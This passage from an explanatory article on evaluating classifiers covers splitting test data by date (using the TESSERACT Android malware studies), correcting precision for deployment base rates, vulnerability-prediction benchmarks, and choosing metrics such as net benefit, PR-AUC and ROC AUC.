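2. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates. The same should apply to the training data, so that the model doesn't learn to tell periods apart.
3. The test set must have the same share of malware as the real stream of apps, which they estimated at about 10%.

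They then tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin is a linear support vector machine that uses features such as an app's permissions and the functions it calls. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in the order of those calls. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024, last revised April 2025) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. All the F1 scores below are for training and test sets with about 10% malware.

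| Split | Drebin, 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | Drebin, 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test set includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on later years | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

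In the first study, replacing cross-validation with a split by date lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. The share of malware stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall. Pendlebury and colleagues point to malware families, groups of closely related programs. Cross-validation will probably put at least one member of each family in the training set, while a detector in use has to classify programs from families that appeared after its training.

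The third row of the table shows the date problem from the four-year example. In the first study, taking the two classes from different periods raised the scores compared with the realistic test. In the second, it lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30 and barely changed DeepDrebin's. A clue about the date raises a model's score if it points to the same class in the training and test sets, and lowers it if it points to the opposite class, which may be why the results differ. With a random split of one pool, the clue points to the same class in both sets, so it can only raise the score.

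The dated test was harder partly for reasons unrelated to leakage. Its detectors trained only on apps from 2014, roughly half as many as the first study used in each round of cross-validation (about 117,000). They also had to work for two years without retraining, which few security companies would accept.

In other respects the dated test was too easy. The constraints apply to the dates of the apps, not of their labels. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, but the team trained on settled verdicts for apps from as late as December 2014 and began testing in January 2015. A company training a detector on 1 January 2015 would have had less reliable labels. The team also left out apps flagged by one to three antivirus programs, which made up about 13% of the source collection and are probably the hardest to classify.

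Dates can be wrong. The team used a date stored in each app and, for 25,000 apps, compared it with the date an antivirus service first recorded the app. The two dates always matched within the study period. The team advises other researchers to discard cases with impossible dates, such as dates in the future.

In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues counted 415 citations of the original TESSERACT paper by September 2024. By their count, 34 of the citing papers had corrected their evaluation for time, 17 for the share of malware and 27 for both. Even if they missed some, most researchers who cited TESSERACT had not changed their tests because of it.

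### Area under time and the changed ranking

A detector that gets worse over time doesn't have a single F1 score, so Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each month and summarise the curve with a measure called area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are the scores for N months, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

For monthly scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, this gives (0.75 + 0.60 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.60. The result is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. A perfect score is 1. Precision, recall or any other score can replace F1.

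Each period needs enough cases to give a reliable score. The team's rule of thumb was at least 1,000 apps, which gives about 100 positives when 10% are malware. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 cases would contain only about ten positives, so for rare events a minimum number of positives is safer than a minimum number of cases.

The new measure changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers, 0.99, but that was on data with 86% malware. In cross-validation with 10% malware, Drebin and DeepDrebin scored about the same. Over the two years of dated tests, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

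This ranking didn't hold for long. In the extended study, DeepDrebin was again ahead after two years, by 0.64 to 0.61, but after four years Drebin had 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. The results for each year explain why:

| AUT in each test year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin was better only in the second year. A company that retrains every year should use the first column and choose Drebin, even though DeepDrebin did better over the full two years and in the original paper. AUT is useful for comparing methods over the period in which someone will use them without retraining, but calculating it over a longer period can lead to the wrong choice.

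### What regular retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much monthly retraining would improve the detectors. In one version, they added every app from the past month to the training data, with its correct label. In others, they added only the apps the detector was least sure about.

| Share of each month's apps labelled and added | Drebin, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|
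| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Retraining with all the apps added recovered about 70% of the difference between the dated score without retraining and the cross-validation score, for both detectors. Most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 therefore came from using an ageing model, and a team that retrains can avoid much of it. Labelling 709 apps, 1% of the apps over two years, raised Drebin's score more than halfway from its lowest to its highest.

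These gains assume that correct labels arrive at the end of each month. If labels took six months, each retrained model would lack the latest six months of malware, and the gains would be smaller. An evaluator can measure these smaller gains by leaving a six-month gap between the training and test data in every rolling window.

### When a random split is the right choice

A random split lets the model train on cases from the whole period, and cross-validation tests it on every case, so the score varies less by chance. A random split gives a valid estimate if nothing drifts, the labels are settled, and the pool has no near-duplicates, because the date of a case then carries no information. Some fields come closer to meeting these conditions than others. For example, Kan and colleagues found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

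A random split is sometimes the right choice. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people who work with the same payment data. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up, while Bob wants to stop new ones as they happen. Alice's unlabelled payments come from the same years as her labelled ones, so a random split matches her task, and a split by date would underestimate her model's performance. Bob needs a split by date because his model will score payments made after the ones it was trained on. The random split works for Alice only if her labelled payments resemble the unlabelled ones, which they won't if investigators checked only the most suspicious payments.

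The evaluator can also run both a random split and a split by time, with training sets of the same size, and compare the scores. If the scores are close, drift and leakage probably matter little, and the evaluator can rely on the random split's estimate, which is more stable. If they are far apart, the evaluator should report the score from the split by time and look for the cause of the difference.

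Within the training period, a random split may work better than a split by time. Developers usually set aside some training cases as a validation set, which they use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues used the newest part of the training period for this. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same future test sets but chose the validation cases at random. Test performance improved by 2.17% on average over eleven methods.

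This is probably because the newest cases are the most useful for training, and a validation set at the end of the period takes them away. In a separate comparison of three methods, removing the resulting delay between the training and test cases improved performance by 1.62% on average, but the random validation sets also raised the standard deviation across runs by 154%. Cai and Ye propose training on the newest cases and validating on older ones. This gave the same average gain and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

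*Beyond IID* found that non-random validation did better on average than random validation for dated and grouped tasks. The benchmark divides the training period into blocks of time and validates on each in turn, so the newest cases still help to train most of the models, and the result need not contradict Cai and Ye. Neither result justifies choosing the final test set at random.

### Do dated splits change which method wins?

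TESSERACT compared three detectors on one kind of data. Rubachev and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight industry datasets on subjects such as insurance sales, loan defaults and delivery times. They split each dataset three times by date and three times at random, with training and test sets of equal size, and compared four methods. Scores were generally worse on the splits by date. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks also shrank on most of the datasets, perhaps because it had benefited more from leaks in the random splits.

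In the main experiment, which used only dated splits, boosted trees and a fairly simple neural network did best. Retrieval-based methods, which predict a case from the most similar cases in the training data, did not do well, although they had been among the leaders on older benchmarks. *TabDivER* (2026) explains that such prediction becomes harder over time because the relationship between features and outcomes changes, so a new case can look like an older one but have a different label.

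Later work suggests that the dates explain only part of this new ranking. TabReD's datasets also have far more features than the older ones, which may make it harder to find similar cases. When Cai and Ye stopped reserving the newest training cases for validation, retrieval-based methods improved the most and the ranking moved back towards the usual one. So some of these methods' poor performance came from how TabReD chose its validation sets.

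The larger benchmark in *Beyond IID* found a similar pattern. It compared older methods, such as boosted trees, with tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then predict new cases from labelled examples without further training. The foundation models were weaker on datasets with dated tests. However, they were also weak on large datasets, and 57% of the datasets with dated tests had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, dated tests no longer made a significant difference. This analysis compares different datasets, so it doesn't contradict the finding that splitting the same dataset in two ways can change the ranking.

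A test split by time also shows whether adding the date as an input improves a model. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports that it helped most of the neural networks tested on TabReD. Cai and Ye found that adding the date as a plain number made three networks slightly worse, while representing daily, weekly and yearly cycles improved them by 0.54% on average. When labels arrive late, a developer should try this only after making sure that both classes cover the same period. Otherwise the model can use the date to learn which cases have had time to be confirmed.

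## Give the test set the class ratio of deployment

A test set from the right dates can still have the wrong class ratio. If half of the test cases are positive but only 1% of cases are positive in deployment, the measured precision and F1 will be far too high, even if the model has the same recall and false positive rate in both settings.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Let π be the base rate. True alarms are then π × recall of all cases, because a share π of the cases is positive and the model flags the recall share of those. False alarms are (1 − π) × false-positive rate. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives precision:

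precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a positive case sets off an alarm into the chance that an alarm comes from a positive case. The model in the running example flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
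| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on balanced data can honestly report an F1 of 0.86, but the bank that buys it will get an F1 of 0.24.

The model is 16 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one (80% / 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 16. On balanced data, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a 94% chance that the case is positive. At a base rate of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 16:99, a 14% chance. For half of its alarms to be right at that base rate, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.8% while keeping its recall at 80%.

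Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the class ratio, because each is calculated within one class. If an evaluator drops negatives at random, both stay the same on average, and so does the ROC curve. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with ROC curves that coincide for two test sets, one with 50% positives and one with 1%.

Both rates will hold in deployment only if the positives and negatives in the test set resemble those in deployment. If the base rate doubles because a new kind of fraud has appeared, recall will probably change too.

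### The same arithmetic in practice

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only 66% of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

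Recall matters much less in this example. If the first detector caught only 70% of intrusions, its precision would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon ignores every alarm.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had real data on which to check the formula. Their detector looks for sudden price moves in S&P 500 futures, which should mark the release of important economic news, and official calendars show which detections are real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

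| Dates searched | Share with a real release | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs report) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation report) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula predicted a precision of 17.7% on the third set, whereas averaging the detector's precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5%. The formula's prediction used the recall measured on the third set, so it was not a pure forecast, but taking both rates from the first Fridays gives about 21%, which is still close. The Federal Reserve dates are useless for this purpose because they include no negatives, so even a detector that accepted every date would have had a precision of 100%.

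A different base rate can also change which model is best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. On balanced data, the same rates would give precisions of 0.99 and 0.94, a difference few buyers would worry about.

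Ranking models by F1 can reverse in the same way. Suppose a stricter model flags 60% of positives and 1% of negatives. On balanced data its F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the running example's model. At a base rate of 1%, its F1 is 0.46 and the other model's is 0.24. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that PR-AUC can also rank two models differently at different base rates. They recommend plotting each score against the base rate, on a logarithmic scale, instead of reporting one number.

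### Estimate the base rate

The best source for the class ratio is usually the organisation's own recent records. The evaluator takes the most recent months with settled labels and divides the number of positives by the number of all cases that would have reached the model. An average over many years can be misleading. In Camel, defect-inducing changes became much rarer over time, so the average would have been too low for the early years and too high for the later ones. If an audit shows that some positives go undetected, the evaluator should add an estimate of their number to the count of positives.

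Without such records, someone has to label a random sample or find a survey of similar cases. Measuring a base rate of about 1% to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 6,100 randomly sampled cases.

Labelling can be more efficient if separate samples answer separate questions. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) evaluates language models that sort texts by theme, and it estimates the base rate from a random sample and precision from a larger set of flagged texts. Recall then follows:

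recall = precision × share of cases flagged / base rate.

In the running example, estimated recall is 13.9% × 5.75% / 1% = 80%. This estimate is sensitive to the base rate. If the base rate estimated from the random sample were 0.8% instead of 1%, estimated recall would be 100%.

When sources disagree about the base rate, the evaluator should first check that they count the same event, since different definitions explain most of the spread in published base rates for exploited vulnerabilities. If a real disagreement remains, a range is better than a single figure. In the running example, a base rate between 0.5% and 2% gives a precision between 7% and 25%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by language models, calculates precision at a stated base rate instead of the one in its test set, so readers can see the assumption.

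The share of live cases that the model flags is a useful check because it needs no labels. The model in the running example should flag 5.75% of cases. If it flags 9% in its first week, either the base rate is above 5% or the false-positive rate is about 8%, and the second is much more likely.

Developers of AI misuse classifiers publish figures of this kind. Anthropic uses classifiers to block attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models, and its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Even if every one of those refusals were a mistake, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the earlier version had increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

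That is very low, but we can't infer from it how many refusals are justified. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt at misuse, at most 20% of the refusals could be correct. If one in 100,000 were, at most 2% could be. Both base rates are invented for illustration. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% in testing. If the updated classifier still catches as many harmful requests, its precision is now almost seven times as high.

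### Correct a balanced result by reweighting

An evaluator who has only a balanced test set can often calculate the precision at the class ratio of deployment. In the running example, the common recipe left 14,400 test cases, half of them positive. The model flags 5,760 of the 7,200 positives and 360 of the 7,200 negatives. The developer had kept one in 99 negatives, so each false alarm represents 99, or 35,640 in total. Precision is therefore 5,760 / (5,760 + 35,640) = 13.9%.

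If nobody recorded how many negatives the developer dropped, the two class ratios are enough. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give the weights, where p_test is the share of positives in the test set and p_real is the base rate:

- Each positive counts p_real / p_test, here 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.
- Each negative counts (1 − p_real) / (1 − p_test), here 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98.

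A negative again counts 99 times as much as a positive, so precision is the same. The evaluator computes F1 from the corrected precision and the unchanged recall. To correct PR-AUC, they apply the weights at every threshold and redraw the curve.

The same method makes scores from different periods comparable. If the base rate rises from 1% in November to 2% in December, the running example's precision rises from 14% to 25% although the model hasn't improved. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry et al., 2019) proposes recalculating such scores at one fixed base rate. The bank still needs the uncorrected precision to plan how many investigators to employ, but the corrected precision shows whether the model has changed.

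Brabec and colleagues advise against dropping cases from the test set to reach the real class ratio, even though this would satisfy TESSERACT's rule about the share of malware, because discarding cases makes the estimate less certain. They used an image classifier to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of a test set. Raising the share to 1% meant discarding about 90% of the pictures. They did this 30 times with different random negatives, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably. Keeping all the pictures and adjusting precision with the formula avoids this source of error.

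### How many cases the test needs

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. If the evaluator samples 1,000 negatives and the model flags 50, the false-positive rate is 5%, but the 95% range is about 3.6% to 6.4%. Holding recall at 80% and the base rate at 1%, this is what more negatives would achieve:

| Negatives in the test | False alarms | 95% range for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 11–18% |
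| 10,000 | 500 | 13–15% |
| 99,000 | 4,950 | 13.6–14.2% |

Negatives are plentiful, so there is rarely a good reason to test on only as many negatives as positives.

The evaluator should keep every positive from the test period, because positives are harder to find than negatives and recall estimates are less certain with fewer of them. A measured recall of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 50 positives and 2.5 points with 1,000.

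Better models need larger test sets, because they produce fewer false positives from which to estimate the false-positive rate. If a model flags only 5 of 1,000 negatives, its estimated precision at a base rate of 1% is 62%, but the false-positive rate is so uncertain that precision could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false-positive rate are each known to within 10% of their own value, estimated precision is off by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the base rate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% that accurately would take almost 400,000 negatives.

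Even if a test produces no false alarms, most alarms in deployment may be false. *BACGUARD* (2026) presents a system that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications. In one test, the system let through all 1,732 harmless requests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22% for the false-positive rate. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the system caught 80% of attacks, a false-positive rate of 0.22% would make almost three-quarters of its alarms false. The bound may also not apply to requests from real users, because a traffic generator produced the test requests.

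### Negatives that someone has chosen

Reweighting assumes that the sampled negatives are typical of all negatives. Suppose the 99,000 negatives in the running example are of two kinds. The model flags 1% of 90,000 routine payments and 45% of 9,000 unusual ones, such as large purchases abroad. That makes 900 + 4,050 = 4,950 false alarms, or 5% overall. A developer who samples only one kind gets the wrong answer even after correcting for the base rate:

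| Negatives in the test set | Measured false-positive rate | Precision after reweighting to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all negatives | 5% | 14% |
| Routine payments only | 1% | 45% |
| Unusual payments only | 45% | 1.8% |

If the developer has sampled both routine and unusual legitimate payments and knows how common each kind is, weighting the two kinds separately solves the problem. Suppose the model flags 10 of 1,000 routine payments and 450 of 1,000 unusual ones. If each routine payment in the sample represents 90 and each unusual one represents 9, the weighted count is 10 × 90 + 450 × 9 = 4,950 false alarms, which is the correct total. Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that is missing from the test set.

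### Risky code commits: 0.805 to 0.016

*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) studies a test set whose class ratio differs from that of deployment. The models predict whether a commit (a saved change to a program's code) introduces a vulnerability. Earlier researchers had used commits that introduced a vulnerability as positives and commits that fixed one as negatives. They left out all other commits, which make up more than 90% of the total in both projects the paper covers, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg.

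The team collected 1,081,882 commits, split them by date and tested eight methods. One method was too slow to run on Linux, so the Linux averages cover the other seven.

| Commits used | Linux, PR-AUC | Linux, ROC AUC | FFmpeg, PR-AUC | FFmpeg, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without ordinary commits | 0.805 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| Trained without them, tested on all commits | 0.017 | 0.681 | 0.076 | 0.676 |
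| Trained and tested on all commits | 0.016 | 0.641 | 0.091 | 0.738 |

On Linux, the average PR-AUC fell by 98%, from 0.805 to 0.016. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the class ratio. They report the Linux ratio of vulnerable to safe commits as 1:217 in the introduction and 1:127 in the results. But they count 922 positives among the 157,961 commits in the Linux test set, which is a ratio of about 1:170, or a base rate of 0.58%.

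A random ranking would therefore have a PR-AUC of about 0.006 on all commits, compared with 0.35 on the test set without ordinary commits. This lower chance level made much of the fall in PR-AUC inevitable, and 0.016 is still almost three times chance. But the class ratio can't explain the whole drop in performance, because it doesn't affect ROC AUC, which also fell a lot.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, a model with a ROC AUC of 0.853 would have a PR-AUC of about 0.77 on the first test set and about 0.07 at a base rate of 0.58%. At that same base rate, a model with a ROC AUC of 0.681 would have a PR-AUC of about 0.014, close to the 0.017 that the team measured for models trained without ordinary commits. The change in class ratio therefore accounts for most of the absolute fall in PR-AUC, but the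 measured value is still only about a quarter of the 0.07 expected from that change alone.

The likely reason is that fixes are easier to recognise than ordinary commits. Some of the methods use the commit message, and some use an input that records whether the commit fixes a defect. When every negative is a fix, a model can do well by recognising fixes without learning much about vulnerabilities.

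Training on all commits didn't help much. Two deep-learning methods, JITFine and DeepJIT, did no better than chance on Linux, although JITFine had been the best on FFmpeg and almost the best on Linux in the easier test.

The FFmpeg data also show why an old base rate can mislead. Positives made up 8.8% of the training commits but only 2.5% of the later test commits, though part of that drop may be due to late labels. With the running example's recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 61% at the training base rate and 29% at the test base rate.

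### Vulnerable functions: patched code and whole projects

In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment with models that search for vulnerabilities in functions, the small units that make up a program. Their dataset, Real-Vul, draws on the entire code of ten projects. The test set has 1,110 functions known to be vulnerable and 913,249 others, a base rate of 0.12%.

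One of the four models, LineVul, had 96% precision and 84% recall on its original dataset. On Real-Vul, its recall was 90% but its precision was 1%. Again, the class ratio explains only part of the drop in precision. LineVul's 89% accuracy on Real-Vul implies that it flagged about 11% of the negatives there, while its original scores imply that it flagged 1% or less of the negatives in its original dataset. With a false-positive rate of 1%, its precision on Real-Vul would have been about 9%. Chakraborty and colleagues examined false alarms by hand and found that the models often reacted to particular words in the code.

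The reported drop in LineVul's AUC from 0.85 to 0.58 doesn't fit the other reported results. A model that flags 90% of positives and 11% of negatives must have a ROC AUC of at least 0.80. The collapse in precision is more credible because it is consistent with the class ratio and the number of false alarms.

Al Debeyan, Madeyski and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hard and easy negative training data on vulnerability prediction*, varied the kind of negative deliberately. Their hard negatives were patched versions of vulnerable functions, which may differ from the originals by only a line or two. Their easy negatives were random functions from the same projects. (With whole commits, fixes were probably the easy negatives, so the same source of negatives can be hard in one task and easy in another.)

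An automated search chose the best model for each dataset. On Java code described by short sequences of programming constructs, the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.50 with only hard negatives and 0.80 with only easy ones. With simpler measurements of the code, it was 0.13 with hard negatives and 0.77 with easy ones. The datasets with easy negatives also had five negatives per positive instead of one, so the datasets differed in class ratio as well as in the kind of negative.

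Models trained on one kind of negative did badly on the other. LineVul had an F1 of 0.92 on its original data, but only 0.01 when it was trained on hard negatives and tested on easy ones. When it was trained on easy negatives and tested on hard ones, its F1 was 0.68, barely above the 0.67 that comes from flagging everything in a balanced test set. The Matthews coefficient of 0.22 better reflects how poorly the model separated positives from negatives.

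Al Debeyan and colleagues recommend testing on whole projects, where patched functions are less than 2% of the total. Hard negatives are still useful for a separate test, because a developer who has just patched a function may want to know whether the patch worked. A model that is good at finding risky functions in a large project may not be able to detect that.

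## Choose metrics that match how the predictions will be used

Even a test set with the right dates and class ratio can produce dozens of different scores. The ones worth reporting depend on what people will do with the predictions. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, sort common metrics by whether users have a fixed budget of cases and whether they know what errors cost:

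| How people use the predictions | What to report |
|---|---|
| Staff check a fixed number of cases | Precision and recall among the top k cases |
| Staff check a varying or unknown number of cases | ROC AUC or PR-AUC |
| Staff act whenever it is worth the cost, and they know the costs | Net benefit or expected cost |
| The same, but they know the costs only roughly | Average cost over the plausible range |
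| Someone else uses the probability | Calibration and a score for the probabilities themselves |

### A fixed number of alerts

Suppose the bank in the running example can investigate 100 cases a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month. The usual threshold produces 5,750 alerts, so investigators would never get to almost half of them. The bank needs to know how many positives are among the cases they do check. If the model's top 100 cases each day include 600 positives over the month, then

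- precision at this budget is 600 / 3,000 = 20%
- recall at this budget is 600 / 1,000 = 60%.

Picking cases at random would give 1% precision and 3% recall. Even a perfect model would reach only 33% precision, because there are 1,000 positives for 3,000 checks. On a fixed test set with a fixed budget, precision and recall rank models in the same order, since each is the number of positives found divided by a constant.

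If investigators can check only 100 cases a day, the evaluator should rank each day's cases separately. A monthly ranking would overstate what they catch if a large attack put 400 of the month's 3,000 highest scores on one day, because they could check only 100 of those. The evaluator should also count results in the same units that investigators check. If one phone call settles every recent payment on a card, the daily limit is 100 cards, and five fraudulent payments on one card count as one success.

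### A cost for each error

A team that can hire more investigators has to decide how many alerts are worth checking. Suppose a check costs €10 and catching a fraud saves €200. A check pays for itself if the chance of fraud is at least 10 / 200 = 5%. If a check costs €20, the chance must be at least 10%.

| Cases checked | Frauds caught | Value at €10 a check | Value at €20 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
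| None | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| 3,000 | 600 | €90,000 | €60,000 |
| 5,750 | 800 | €102,500 | €45,000 |
| All 100,000 | 1,000 | −€800,000 | −€1,800,000 |

Going from 3,000 to 5,750 checks catches 200 more frauds, so only 7.3% of the extra checks find fraud. The extra checks are worthwhile at €10 each but not at €20. The overall precision of 13.9% would not show this, because it includes the easy cases the model ranks highest.

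Net benefit expresses the same calculation without a currency. For a break-even probability t and n cases,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At t = 5%, each false alarm cancels 1/19 of the benefit of catching one fraud, so the net benefit is (800 − 4,950 / 19) / 100,000 = 0.0054. The 5,750 checks are worth as much as catching 539 frauds with no false alarms.

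Van Calster and colleagues advise comparing a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and treating no one. At a 10% threshold, their ovarian tumour model, ADNEX, has a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every patient advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.43, calculated from their published counts. Almost half of the 894 women had malignant tumours, so operating on everyone was already a strong policy. Although ADNEX has a ROC AUC of 0.91, its advantage over that policy is equivalent to about 13 additional true positives.

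Expected cost adds up the cost of misses and false alarms, and the user chooses the threshold that minimizes the total. The user must choose it on validation data, because choosing it on the test set would make the result look too good.

If experts disagree about how to weigh false positives against false negatives, the evaluator can average over the range of weightings they consider plausible. Flores and colleagues did this for breast cancer risk, where recommended treatment thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Of the four models they compared, the one tuned for a 2% threshold had the largest error over all thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three) but the smallest within the disputed range (0.00055, against 0.00066).

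### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classification reported accuracy. Accuracy gives a missed positive and a false alarm the same weight, so in the running example, flagging nothing is more accurate than using the model.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the model doesn't flag, or (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5% in the running example. At a base rate of 1%, it gives one missed positive the same weight as 99 false alarms, but the bank's actual cost ratio at €10 a check is 19 to 1 (€190 against €10).

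This can lead to the wrong choice. The stricter model from the previous section flags 60% of positives and 1% of negatives, so its balanced accuracy is only 79.5%. If each check costs €10, it is worth €104,100 a month, slightly more than the other model's €102,500. If each check costs €20, it is worth €88,200 a month, almost twice as much as the other model.

Balanced accuracy is defensible when the number of negatives per positive roughly matches how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. It is also reasonable for checking whether a model performs equally well on test sets with different base rates, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It is a poor guide to how many false alarms staff will face.

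### A probability passed to someone else

If a lender uses a default probability to set an interest rate, the probability itself has to be accurate, and ranking borrowers correctly isn't enough. The simplest check is to divide the number of positives observed by the number the model predicted. For the tumour model ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

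A model can pass that check by overestimating some risks and underestimating others. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed share of positives at each predicted probability. Analysts often draw it by splitting the predictions into ten equal groups, which works badly for rare events. In the running example, the top group would contain more than 800 of the 1,000 positives and would average risks from a few per cent to near certainty into one point. Narrower groups at the top solve this if each still has enough positives. Training on resampled data usually damages calibration, so the evaluator should draw the plot after any correction.

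The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it measures calibration and ranking together. A perfect score is 0, but when positive cases are rare, a model can score close to 0 without distinguishing between cases. In the running example, predicting 1% for every case scores 0.0099. Dividing a model's score by 0.0099 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a scaled score, where 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the base rate.

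### The dispute over ROC AUC and PR-AUC

Researchers often compare models before anyone has set a budget or a cost, and they disagree about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead readers, because the curve stays the same when positives become rarer and precision falls. In their simulation, about 75% of a model's alarms at one threshold are correct on balanced data, but only about 25% are correct with ten times as many negatives. They also simulated two models with the same ROC AUC of 0.8, although one was clearly better at the top of the ranking. The ROC curves and PR-AUC both showed this difference.

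Two hypothetical models show how large that difference can be. Each sorts the 100,000 cases into a suspicious group and an ordinary group, and orders the cases within each group at random. Model A's suspicious group has 610 positives and 990 negatives, while Model B's has 900 positives and 29,700 negatives.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PR-AUC at a 1% base rate | 0.24 | 0.03 |
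| PR-AUC on a balanced test set | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Precision among the top 1,600 cases | 38% | 2.9% |
| Cases to check to find 900 positives | 74,800 | 30,600 |

A fraud team that can make 1,600 checks a month should choose Model A, but ROC AUC doesn't show this. A screening programme that must find 90% of positives should instead choose Model B, even though its PR-AUC is far lower.

That second case is close to the objection that McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They reject the common claim that PR-AUC is better whenever positives are rare. Their argument starts by setting the threshold at the score t of each positive in turn. If π is the base rate, then

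ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of cases flagged at t],

where FPR is the false-positive rate. ROC AUC gives all these false-positive rates the same weight. PR-AUC divides each by the share of cases flagged, so false positives count more at strict thresholds, where the model flags few cases.

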